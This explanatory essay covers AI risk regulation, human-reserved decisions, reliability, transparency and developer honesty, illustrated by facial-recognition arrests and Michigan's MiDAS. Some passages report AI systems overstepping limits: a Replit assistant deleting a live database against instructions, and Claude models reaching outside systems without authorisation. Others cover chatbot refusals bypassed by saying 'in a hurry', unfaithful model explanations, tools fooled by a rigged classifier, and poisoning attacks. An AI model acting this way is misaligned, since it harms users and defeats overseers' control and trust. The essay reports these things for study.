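# What makes an AI application risky, and which decisions should stay with humans

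## Risk, applications and human-only decisions: the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in decisions about loans, welfare benefits and arrests. Lawmakers tend to regulate it by risk, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. There is also a view that people should make certain decisions themselves, however good the machines become. Both ideas depend on distinctions that people blur in everyday speech, starting with the one between an AI model and what people use it for.

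### One model, two uses

Rekognition is an image-analysis service that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells to other organisations. Its face-matching feature follows the same steps for every customer. It finds the face in a picture, crops and straightens it, turns it into a list of numbers, and compares that list with the list for another face to produce a similarity score. The customer picks a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a possible match.

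The right threshold depends on the use. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that 80% may be enough for an app that sorts someone's own photographs, where a few wrong matches are tolerable. For police work it recommends 99%, with a human to weigh the candidates the search returns, because even a score of 99% does not guarantee that two pictures show the same person.

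A facial recognition error that would only mislabel a cousin in a photo album can put a man in jail when it happens in a police investigation. That happened to Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police arrested him after a match identified him as the person behind a fraudulent check, and prosecutors dropped the charges only after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

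The two uses differ in the probability of a mistake as well as its severity. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. Comparing a picture with the 50 people in a family album has about a one in 2,000 chance of producing a false match. Searching one million mugshots at the same error rate produces ten false matches on average, and the real culprit may not be in the database.

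The *model* here is the trained software that turns an input (two faces) into an output (a score). An *application* is an AI system put to a particular use in a particular setting. Here it includes the model, a threshold, a database, an operator and the people whose faces the model compares. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) identifies the risks of foundation models, which are large models that can serve many different tasks, mainly from how they are used. Judging those risks requires knowing what problem the model is meant to solve, what information goes into it, who its users are, and whether it is public-facing or internal to an organisation. In *Rekognition face matching*, a technical summary of the product, AWS similarly advises customers to test the service on their own material, separately for each use.

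The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also ties risk to the application by sorting AI systems into risk levels. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), these levels apply only to systems, and general-purpose models have their own requirements.

The model still matters, because an inaccurate face matcher is worse than an accurate one in either use. General-purpose models are harder to assess because nobody can list all their uses in advance. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) calls large language models "multi-hazard systems" for this reason. The same text generator can contribute to a wrong diagnosis, a bad stock market investment or a piece of malware. Inspecting the model alone can therefore reveal some of what might go wrong, but not how likely or severe the harm would be for people the inspector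 doesn't know about.

### Provider and deployer

The AI Act names the two parties that usually shape an application. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online edition of that part of the law, defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The everyday word is "developer". A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A police department using an AI system is therefore a deployer, but someone using one to sort holiday pictures is not. In the cases that matter most, the deployer is an organisation using the system on or for other people.

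One product can involve several companies. A firm that builds a photo app on someone else's face-matching model and sells the app under its own brand is the provider of that app.

The distinction between provider and deployer matters because they know and control different things. The provider knows how the system works and states its *intended purpose*, which covers both the intended use and the conditions for it. The deployer knows the setting and makes the choices there. For example, AWS can recommend a threshold of 99% for police work, but its customers set the threshold. The Act has a term for some of the problems this causes, *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. A fair example is a detective treating an investigative lead as proof.

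### Risk and its three components

The AI Act defines *risk* as the probability that a harm will occur, combined with the severity of that harm. An amendment in July 2026 did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms. The definition comes from product safety. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces it to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a 2014 document that underlies many international safety standards and uses nearly the same words. This definition counts only bad outcomes, whereas economists sometimes use "risk" to mean variability, so that an investment is risky if it might do unusually well or unusually badly.

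The usual way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them. A harm of 1,000 units with a probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a risk of 0.1, while a harm of 5 units with a probability of 1 in 10 has a risk of 0.5, which is five times as high. Similarly, Zanotti and colleagues note that a huge volcanic eruption may pose less risk than a moderate one if it is unlikely enough. The Act's definition uses only the word "combination", which leaves room to treat a rare catastrophe as worse than multiplication would imply.

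Neither number means much until someone has said what might happen. The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick included this in their 1981 account of risk, which has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A scenario needs more detail than "the face matcher fails", such as "the face matcher returns a stranger's mugshot and a detective asks for a warrant". The second half of that scenario comes only from the application.

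Zanotti and colleagues go further and borrow a scheme from research on natural disasters, which divides risk into components.

- *Hazard* is what can go wrong: the source of the harm, how strong it is and how often it strikes.
- *Exposure* is who or what stands in its way.
- *Vulnerability* is how badly it hurts those it reaches, given their condition and their means of protecting themselves.

This breakdown keeps probability and severity but spreads them across hazard, exposure and vulnerability. That is useful in practice because each component is a separate place to intervene. Governments removed a hazard when they banned asbestos. Closing a cracked bridge reduces exposure without repairing the crack. Shelters and evacuation plans make people near a volcano less vulnerable. In the police case, a higher threshold reduces the hazard, a smaller database reduces exposure, and quick access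 to a lawyer who can see the match evidence makes a wrongly identified suspect less vulnerable.

The main component of risk varies between AI applications. A system that looks for skin cancer may be more accurate than a doctor, but a missed tumour can kill, so hazard is the main concern. A system that recommends videos or products does little damage in any single case, but it reaches almost everyone on a platform, and concerns about privacy, addiction or manipulation apply at that scale. For social robots used with older adults or children with autism, Zanotti and colleagues rate the hazard as fairly low (most errors are social blunders) and exposure as limited, but they are concerned about who the users are.

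The same act can carry very different risks. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop gave the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but can do real harm in the home of someone who needs assistance (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). They also illustrated a difference in exposure by contrasting one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports an attempt to measure the effect of user vulnerability by scoring chatbot safety once without knowledge of the user and once for specific user profiles.

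Risk requires all three components. A hazard poses no risk if it cannot reach anyone or cannot hurt the people it reaches. The components also affect each other, so scoring them separately can mislead. For example, a recommender system that exploits compulsive shoppers is worrying because it combines wide exposure with a particular vulnerability. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *AI Risk Assessment* that an assessor should start from a realistic scenario and ask how the components combine in it. Following research on climate change, they add a fourth component, how people respond to a danger.

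### Recommendation and decision

The AI Act lists both "recommendations" and "decisions" among the outputs an AI system can produce. A *recommendation* is an output that someone still has to act on, while a *decision* settles what happens to a person. For example, a face match is at most a recommendation, and an arrest based on it is a decision.

In November 2026 the federal judge in Osorio's case, S. Chad Meredith, gave the distinction legal weight. ID Tech reports that he held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and refused to dismiss the suit against the detective. The ruling did not settle the disputed facts; the detective denies wrongdoing, and the case continues. According to the complaint, the department's own policy already treated face matches as leads that cannot establish identity by themselves.

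Humans took part at every step that led to Osorio's arrest, but the complaint says no one adequately checked the match. Adding a human check may not help much if the person only looks again at the same two photographs. AWS cites a study by the US standards institute NIST as showing that even older software could outperform people at recognising faces. AWS has a product to sell, but if the finding holds, the useful human contribution is to check other evidence, such as where the suspect was that day.

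The person who decides must also see that evidence. A pending Florida lawsuit concerns Robert Dillon, a crabber whom police identified through facial recognition as a suspect in an attempted child abduction. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, reports the allegation that other searches had produced contradictory face matches and no trace of Dillon's vehicles on licence plate readers, and that the judge who signed the warrant saw none of this. If this is true, a human made the decision, but the choice of which results to show the judge had already largely determined it. How much a person must contribute for the law to count a decision as human is a separate question.

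### Five arrangements

"Keep a human in charge" can mean several things, so people who agree on the slogan may want incompatible rules. School admission is a useful example because a school could organise it in any of four ways. The fifth arrangement, a ban, needs a different example.

| Arrangement | Part of AI | Part of humans | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use forbidden to everyone | None: nobody may put AI to this use | No human sign-off makes the use acceptable | Social scoring |
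| Strictly human-only task | None, not even as adviser | Do the whole task | A committee reads every application without AI summaries, scores or rankings |
| Reserved decision | May inform the decision | Decide every case | Software ranks the applicants, and the committee decides on each one |
| Automated decision with human review on request | Decides first | Decide again if the person affected asks | Software rejects an applicant, who can have a member of staff reconsider |
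| Full automation | Decides, with no review of single cases | Design the system and choose its criteria | Software admits or rejects, and the applicant has nobody to turn to |

The Bundesnetzagentur describes social scoring as AI systems that analyse people's behaviour to evaluate them socially or politically. The EU has prohibited it since February 2025. Such a ban and a human-only rule both keep AI out, but for different reasons. A school that bars AI from admissions still wants somebody to choose the pupils. Opponents of social scoring object to the scoring itself, so having an official approve each score by hand would not satisfy them.

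Arguments most often go wrong over the difference between a strictly human-only task and a reserved decision. People decide in both, but a machine's ranking affects which files the committee reads carefully and which it skims. Someone who only wants an accountable person to make the choice can accept that influence, while someone who thinks a machine's assessment of a child should play no part can't accept the ranking at all.

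Review on request is weaker than a reserved decision because the applicant has to ask for the review. Suppose software wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and 5% of them ask for a review. Staff then look at 50 of the mistakes, and the other 950 stand. The families who ask are unlikely to be a random sample, and nobody appeals against a wrongful admission. Under full automation, though, staff would not review even those 50. In both arrangements the first outcome is a *solely automated decision*, a decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement.

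Full automation is ordinary for many uses, such as spam filtering. AWS gives the example of an employee check that combines a badge with a face match at the 99% threshold, and sees no need for human review.

### Two questions

Anyone thinking of handing a task to AI has to consider how risky the use is and whether a human should make the decision even when the risk is low.

A high risk of harm does not always mean that a human should make the decision. For example, a wrong decision about whether to fire an airbag can kill, and that is a reason to automate it, because a person would be far too slow.

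By contrast, suppose a school's admissions software makes fewer mistakes than its committee did, treats no group worse than another, and corrects its few errors within a week. The risk is low by the Act's definition. A rejected applicant might still complain that no one considered her, or that no one will answer for the decision. Better software would not resolve either complaint, because neither is about the error rate.

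Defenders of the risk approach can count the affront of being judged by a machine as a harm, which makes the second question part of the first. But this is an odd sort of risk, because the harm is certain for everyone who minds, whether the decision is right or wrong, and a more reliable system does not make it less likely. The two sides disagree about whether such a harm exists and how much it weighs against a more accurate decision, and the definition of risk cannot settle that.

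## The reliability and safety of the system

An application's risk depends partly on how often the system goes wrong and partly on what happens when it does. *Reliability* is how consistently a system gives correct results in the conditions where people use it. *Safety* is how well its design and surroundings prevent or contain harm when it fails or someone misuses it. A railway signal that often breaks but always turns red when it does is unreliable but fairly safe. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German catalogue for auditing AI applications, lists reliability and safety as separate dimensions.

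### What an accuracy figure leaves out

People usually quote an AI system's average accuracy, the share of a test set that it gets right. This average is little guide to *consistency*, which is whether the system gets the same task right every time. It also doesn't show *calibration*, which is whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated system is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A system may also do much worse than its average on cases unlike its training data.

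Average accuracy can mislead when a system looks for something rare. Suppose an agency runs 100,000 benefit claims through a fraud detector. One percent of the claims are fraudulent, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both the fraudulent and the honest claims. It catches 950 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Only about 16% of the flagged claims are fraudulent, so a clerk who treats a flag as proof of fraud will be wrong about five times out of six.

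A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99% of these claims, which is more accurate than the detector, but it would catch no fraud. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fraud is among the claimants. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, the same detector would make 9,500 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, so about 68% of its flags would be correct. An agency therefore needs to know what share of flags are correct among its own claimants, which it can't learn from a vendor's accuracy figure.

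### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide fraud cases. MiDAS was not AI in the modern sense. According to Government Technology, it operated without human backup until August 7, 2015, and decided cases from as far back as 2007.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the fullest count of the program's errors. The agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the program had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that investigators had also handled, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

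Some sources give higher figures. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives a 93% failure rate, which comes from an early batch of 22,427 cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives 92%, because a state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the accusation. However, people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The 85% figure is the better estimate because it covers all the unappealed findings that the program made on its own.

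The reversal rate is still not an error rate over all claims, because it doesn't show how MiDAS did on the claims it didn't flag. The imaginary detector above is right 95% of the time even though 84% of its accusations are false, so a system can have high overall accuracy when most of its accusations are wrong. In most of the reversed cases, the claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so the mistake was to penalize them for fraud.

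### Right once and right every time

A language model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone asks again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens on easy questions. The paper's benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, has 544 such questions, including how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

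The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout but require the same skill. The researchers kept a family only if at least three out of four people solved the original without tools. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. The scores they computed include the chance that a single answer is correct and the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, are all correct.

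| Model | One answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on single answers, but by 29 points when all 16 answers to a question must be correct. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across questions, its chance of getting all 16 right would be about 70%. It does better because its errors are mostly on the same few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model never gets right and half from questions that it gets right only sometimes. Asking a question again will show a user that a model's answers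 vary, but it won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so these scores are not error rates for everyday use. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers, so an application that handles only text carries less risk. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 answers right between 83% and 97% of the time.

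Small error rates do more damage in long tasks. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.98% of steps right.

Real errors may cluster, although it is convenient to assume they are independent. The agent would complete 99% of its tasks if all the errors fell in the same few runs, but only 50% if no two errors fell in the same run. Repairs also change the result a great deal. An agent that notices and fixes four out of five of its errors has a failure rate of 0.2% per step, and it completes about 90% of its tasks if errors are independent.

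### Confidence and unfamiliar conditions

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general assistant jobs from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated customer-service requests to an airline from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

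The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the score is designed to exclude accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant jobs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents mostly coped with broken tools, but many had trouble when the researchers reworded an instruction. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test. The table above covers some of these newer models, and most of them still show a wide gap.

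Calibration has improved noticeably, but it is not enough by itself. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its user can't tell which 30% to check. The user also needs *discrimination*, meaning higher confidence on the successes than on the failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination generally improved in customer service but not on the assistant jobs, where some of the most recent models did worse.

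When a question resembles a familiar one, a model can answer the familiar one instead. Kelly and colleagues found this mistake in 8% of the wrong answers they examined. For example, the model gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after they had changed its key condition. The same mistake can happen with voting rules. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that these rules differ from state to state and often from county to county, and can change between elections. A model could give a rule from another place or an earlier election because it looks much like the correct one.

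Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*), based on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's programming interface. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar.

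Other tests produced very different numbers. States United's *AI and Elections* reports error rates of 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in one round and no verifiable errors in a later one, although many answers were incomplete. In a Forum AI test covered by Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The tests put different questions to different products at different times, so their results don't contradict each other, and a deployer can't use any of them as the error rate for its own voter helpline.

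### What happens after an error

Fewer than half of the wrong answers in the October test could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. An error like this can lead people to lose their chance to vote, whereas a date that was too early would have made them hurry.

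Rabanser and colleagues measure safety as one minus risk, where risk is defined in the usual way as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of the violations. They exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average. In their customer-service tests, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

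The harm an error does also depends on how soon somebody notices it. Michigan later reversed 85% of the findings MiDAS made on its own, which comes to about 34,000 cases in 22 months, or roughly 1,550 a month if they were evenly spread. Catching the problem after two months would have limited the total to about 3,000. Open Minds reports that it took so long partly because the agency failed to give the accused proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The people with the most reason to spot the mistakes often didn't know about them. Some of the pressure for a review came from outside the agency. Michigan Public (2016) reported that US Representative Sander Levin was still calling for a full review more than a year after the automated decisions had ended.

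A *fallback* is what happens when the system can't do the job. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a system behaves reliably if it detects a gap in its reasoning and then abstains or passes the case to a human. Benchmarks often score this differently. Humanity's First Exam, for example, counts a refusal as a failure, which is fair for a task as simple as counting mugs.

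Counting only correct answers would be a poor way to judge a chatbot that tells people about voting deadlines. One chatbot might answer 100 questions and get 95 right, while another refers 20 of the 100 voters to the election office and gets 79 of the other 80 right. The second chatbot gives fewer correct answers, but it misinforms one voter instead of five. This approach works only if the chatbot declines the questions it would probably get wrong, so discrimination, the ability to identify those questions, matters for safety too.

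*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the damage. An airline can correct a wrong refund. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The severity of that damage depends largely on whether somebody kept a copy. MiDAS's victims got some of their money back, but repayment could not undo the years they had waited for it. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and Bridge Michigan reports that the state spent another $20 million in 2022 to settle a class-action lawsuit.

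A less accurate system can be safer if its decisions are easier to reverse. In the earlier example of 100,000 benefit claims, a detector that is right 98% of the time and stops payments as soon as it flags a claim would cut off 1,980 honest people. The 95% detector flags 4,950 honest people, but the agency could keep paying them until they have had a chance to respond. This would harm fewer honest people as long as fewer than 40% of those 4,950 lose their benefits in the end. However, the agency would miss 50 frauds instead of 20 and keep paying the frauds it catches for longer. This approach also works only if the agency's letters reach claimants, which is where Michigan failed.

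Resistance to misuse needs its own tests. A system that fails on one input in a thousand is 99.9% accurate, but an attacker who finds that input can make it fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements. Pan and colleagues describe two such attacks, planting false material in the documents an agent searches and adding false entries to its memory to steer its later actions. ISD has shown that hostile actors can influence chatbots on topics where good information is scarce.

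Users can sometimes get past a chatbot's safeguards with little effort. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and Bot Mutiny reports that all five declined at first. Telling them that the user was "in a hurry" got around most of the refusals, and after two or three prompts four of the five produced lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to provoke such answers and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often voters would see these lists, but the safeguard is meant to work even when users try to get around it.

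### The same error everywhere

Ten copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, while ten loan officers with the same error rate will make different ones. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant, leaving no other lender to try, is about one in three million. If all five use the same system on the same data, that chance can be as high as one in 20, even though the average number of wrong rejections is the same.

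Buying from different companies may not solve this. In one family of spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models from three companies failed the same variant, though the models had little trouble with the other three questions. Using one AI system to check another has the same weakness. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' separate reliabilities as if they were independent. If three checkers each miss 5% of errors, together they would miss one in 8,000 if their failures were independent, but could miss nearly one in 20 if they were copies of the same checker.

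Uniformity has advantages if someone monitors the system for errors. A mistake that every copy makes is easier to spot in the statistics than scattered human errors, and the provider can fix it everywhere with one update.

### The human error rate

A machine's error rate is hard to judge without the human rate on the same task. Kelly and colleagues measured the human rate for the original questions in their benchmark. Individual people answered 90.8% of them correctly, while the best model got 97.8% of single answers right across the whole benchmark. The selection of questions favoured the humans, because the researchers chose questions that models got wrong and dropped those that too many people failed. Nobody asked the people the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 16-answer scores.

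The comparison between people and models also depends heavily on the task. Among the candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A benefits office could therefore find that software is better than its clerks at applying the rules but worse at reading a scanned form.

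In the year to September 2016, after MiDAS had stopped deciding cases alone, judges reversed or modified 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions that came before them. Comparing this with the 85% doesn't show that people were twice as good as the program, because claimants choose which decisions to appeal and often bring new facts to the hearing. A fair test would give the same random sample of claims to the program and to caseworkers, then check both sets of decisions against a careful investigation.

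Such a test should also include people and software working together, since that is often the real alternative. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant yet unacceptable working alone.

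## Transparency and the integrity of the developer

Comparing a system fairly with people who do the same task requires access to the system, records of its results and permission to publish them. The provider often controls all three. *Transparency* is how much outsiders can learn about a system, its use and the reasons for a particular result. *Developer integrity* is whether the developer tells the truth about its system and keeps its safety commitments when doing so is against its interests. Both affect the chance that someone notices a fault in time to prevent harm, although neither makes any single output more accurate.

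### What outsiders need to know

People can object to an AI system only if they know it was used on them, and often they don't know, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee heard about software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker who thinks her manager spotted a problem will argue with the manager about her work. If she knew that software had flagged her, she could ask what data it used and whether that data was hers.

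Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This helps someone talking to a chatbot, but not a worker whose manager is reading the software's output. The Act also requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. The rules for those systems apply from December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

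Deployers, regulators and researchers need to know how the provider built and tested a system. Otherwise, an organisation may install one that works badly on its own cases. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) documents an example. Epic, a US health-records company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it did so 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Epic objected that hospitals should first tune the model to their own patients. That is reasonable, but a hospital needs to know a good deal about how the model works to tune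 it well.

The person affected and any official who reviews the decision also need to know why the system gave this particular result. A credit score may be low because the applicant's file contains a stranger's debt, and nobody will correct the entry if she learns only that her score was too low.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law because it gave the customer neither "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor sufficient reasons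 why it couldn't provide it. It was still unclear what the firm had to disclose, so the Austrian courts referred the case to the Court of Justice (case C-203/22).

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the explanation of an automated credit decision must let the customer understand and challenge it, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither the formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

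Companies often answer such requests by pointing to trade secrets. According to Mondaq, the ruling requires them to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Mondaq expects disputes about when and how this should happen, and more work for the authorities. The customer also has to ask for the explanation, and few people will go to court over a €10 phone contract.

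### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation can satisfy a customer and still be wrong about what the system did. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that her income was too low. Anyone with access to the system can check this by entering the same application with a higher income. If the system still rejects it, income alone did not explain the result. If the system accepts it, the explanation is true but may be incomplete, because a different postcode might also have changed the result and the lender chose to mention only income.

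A dishonest developer can also fool the tools that produce explanations, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP are popular tools that alter an input many times and record how the output changes. The altered cases tend to look unlike real people, so the researchers built a classifier that could recognise them. It judged real criminal defendants by race but used a harmless feature whenever it detected an artificial case. The tools then mostly attributed its decisions to the harmless feature.

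Language models can give false explanations without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong. Their explanations gave arguments about the question and almost never mentioned the pattern.

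Those models are long obsolete, but training can still create the same problem. If a developer rewards a model for written reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write whatever scores well. Anthropic has disclosed that it exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz lists this among several alarming facts and credits the company with disclosing them voluntarily.

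### Integrity and competence

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It gives three grounds for trust. *Ability* is skill in the area concerned. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is sticking to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and one sign of it is actions that match words. Developer integrity is a narrower idea that covers honesty and promises, so a company can have it without caring much about its users.

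A case at Anthropic shows that a developer's ability and integrity do not always go together. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that mattered. In August, while collecting material for METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, it found the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

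Anthropic missed the fourth incident, which was a failure of ability, but publishing it is some evidence of the company's integrity. That evidence is not very strong, because Anthropic was preparing to share transcripts with METR anyway.

A developer's honesty affects risk because most evidence about a system comes from the company that sells it. Suppose one in five systems on the market has a serious defect, and developers' tests detect it 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If every developer reports honestly, a system with a clean report has about a 2.4% chance of being defective. If a quarter of developers would publish a clean report whatever they found, the chance rises to about 7.5%, even though the reports look the same. For a system from one of those developers, the chance is still 20%, the same as with no report. The AI Act increases reliance on developers' honesty by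 letting some providers judge whether their own systems count as high-risk.

### Appraising the company

From 2017 to 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried judging medical software companies as well as their products. Nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung, took part in its Software Precertification pilot. The FDA planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether it had a "proactive culture". Companies that did well would get quicker product reviews and then report on how their products performed in real use. The idea was appealing because companies change software far more often than an agency can review it.

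The FDA concluded in its final report that it could not run such a programme under its existing legal powers, which are designed for reviewing devices. A permanent version would have needed a new law from Congress. The FDA had to fit the pilot into an existing approval route and few products went through, so the pilot ended without showing whether a good appraisal predicts a safe product.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which covers how these companies assign responsibility for the most serious risks. Companies that sign must decide who oversees the risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it. They must give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Measure 8.3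 also requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture".

The code lists specific signs of such a culture. For example, staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, they use the internal reporting channels, and the company does not retaliate against them. An outsider could check most of these, although staff at a company that punishes dissent may also say they are comfortable.

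Quality-management standards require written procedures for design, testing, data and complaints, with a named person responsible for each. In October 2026, the European standards bodies published one for organisations that provide AI systems. According to the European Parliament's timeline, it was the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, and the law presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the matching requirements. Following the code of practice does not give a company that presumption. Good procedures make false statements harder to keep up because they leave a trail of documents, but they can't make a company honest.

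### Duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. This makes it harder for a company to hide that it has broken a commitment in its framework, though it can still openly change the commitment.

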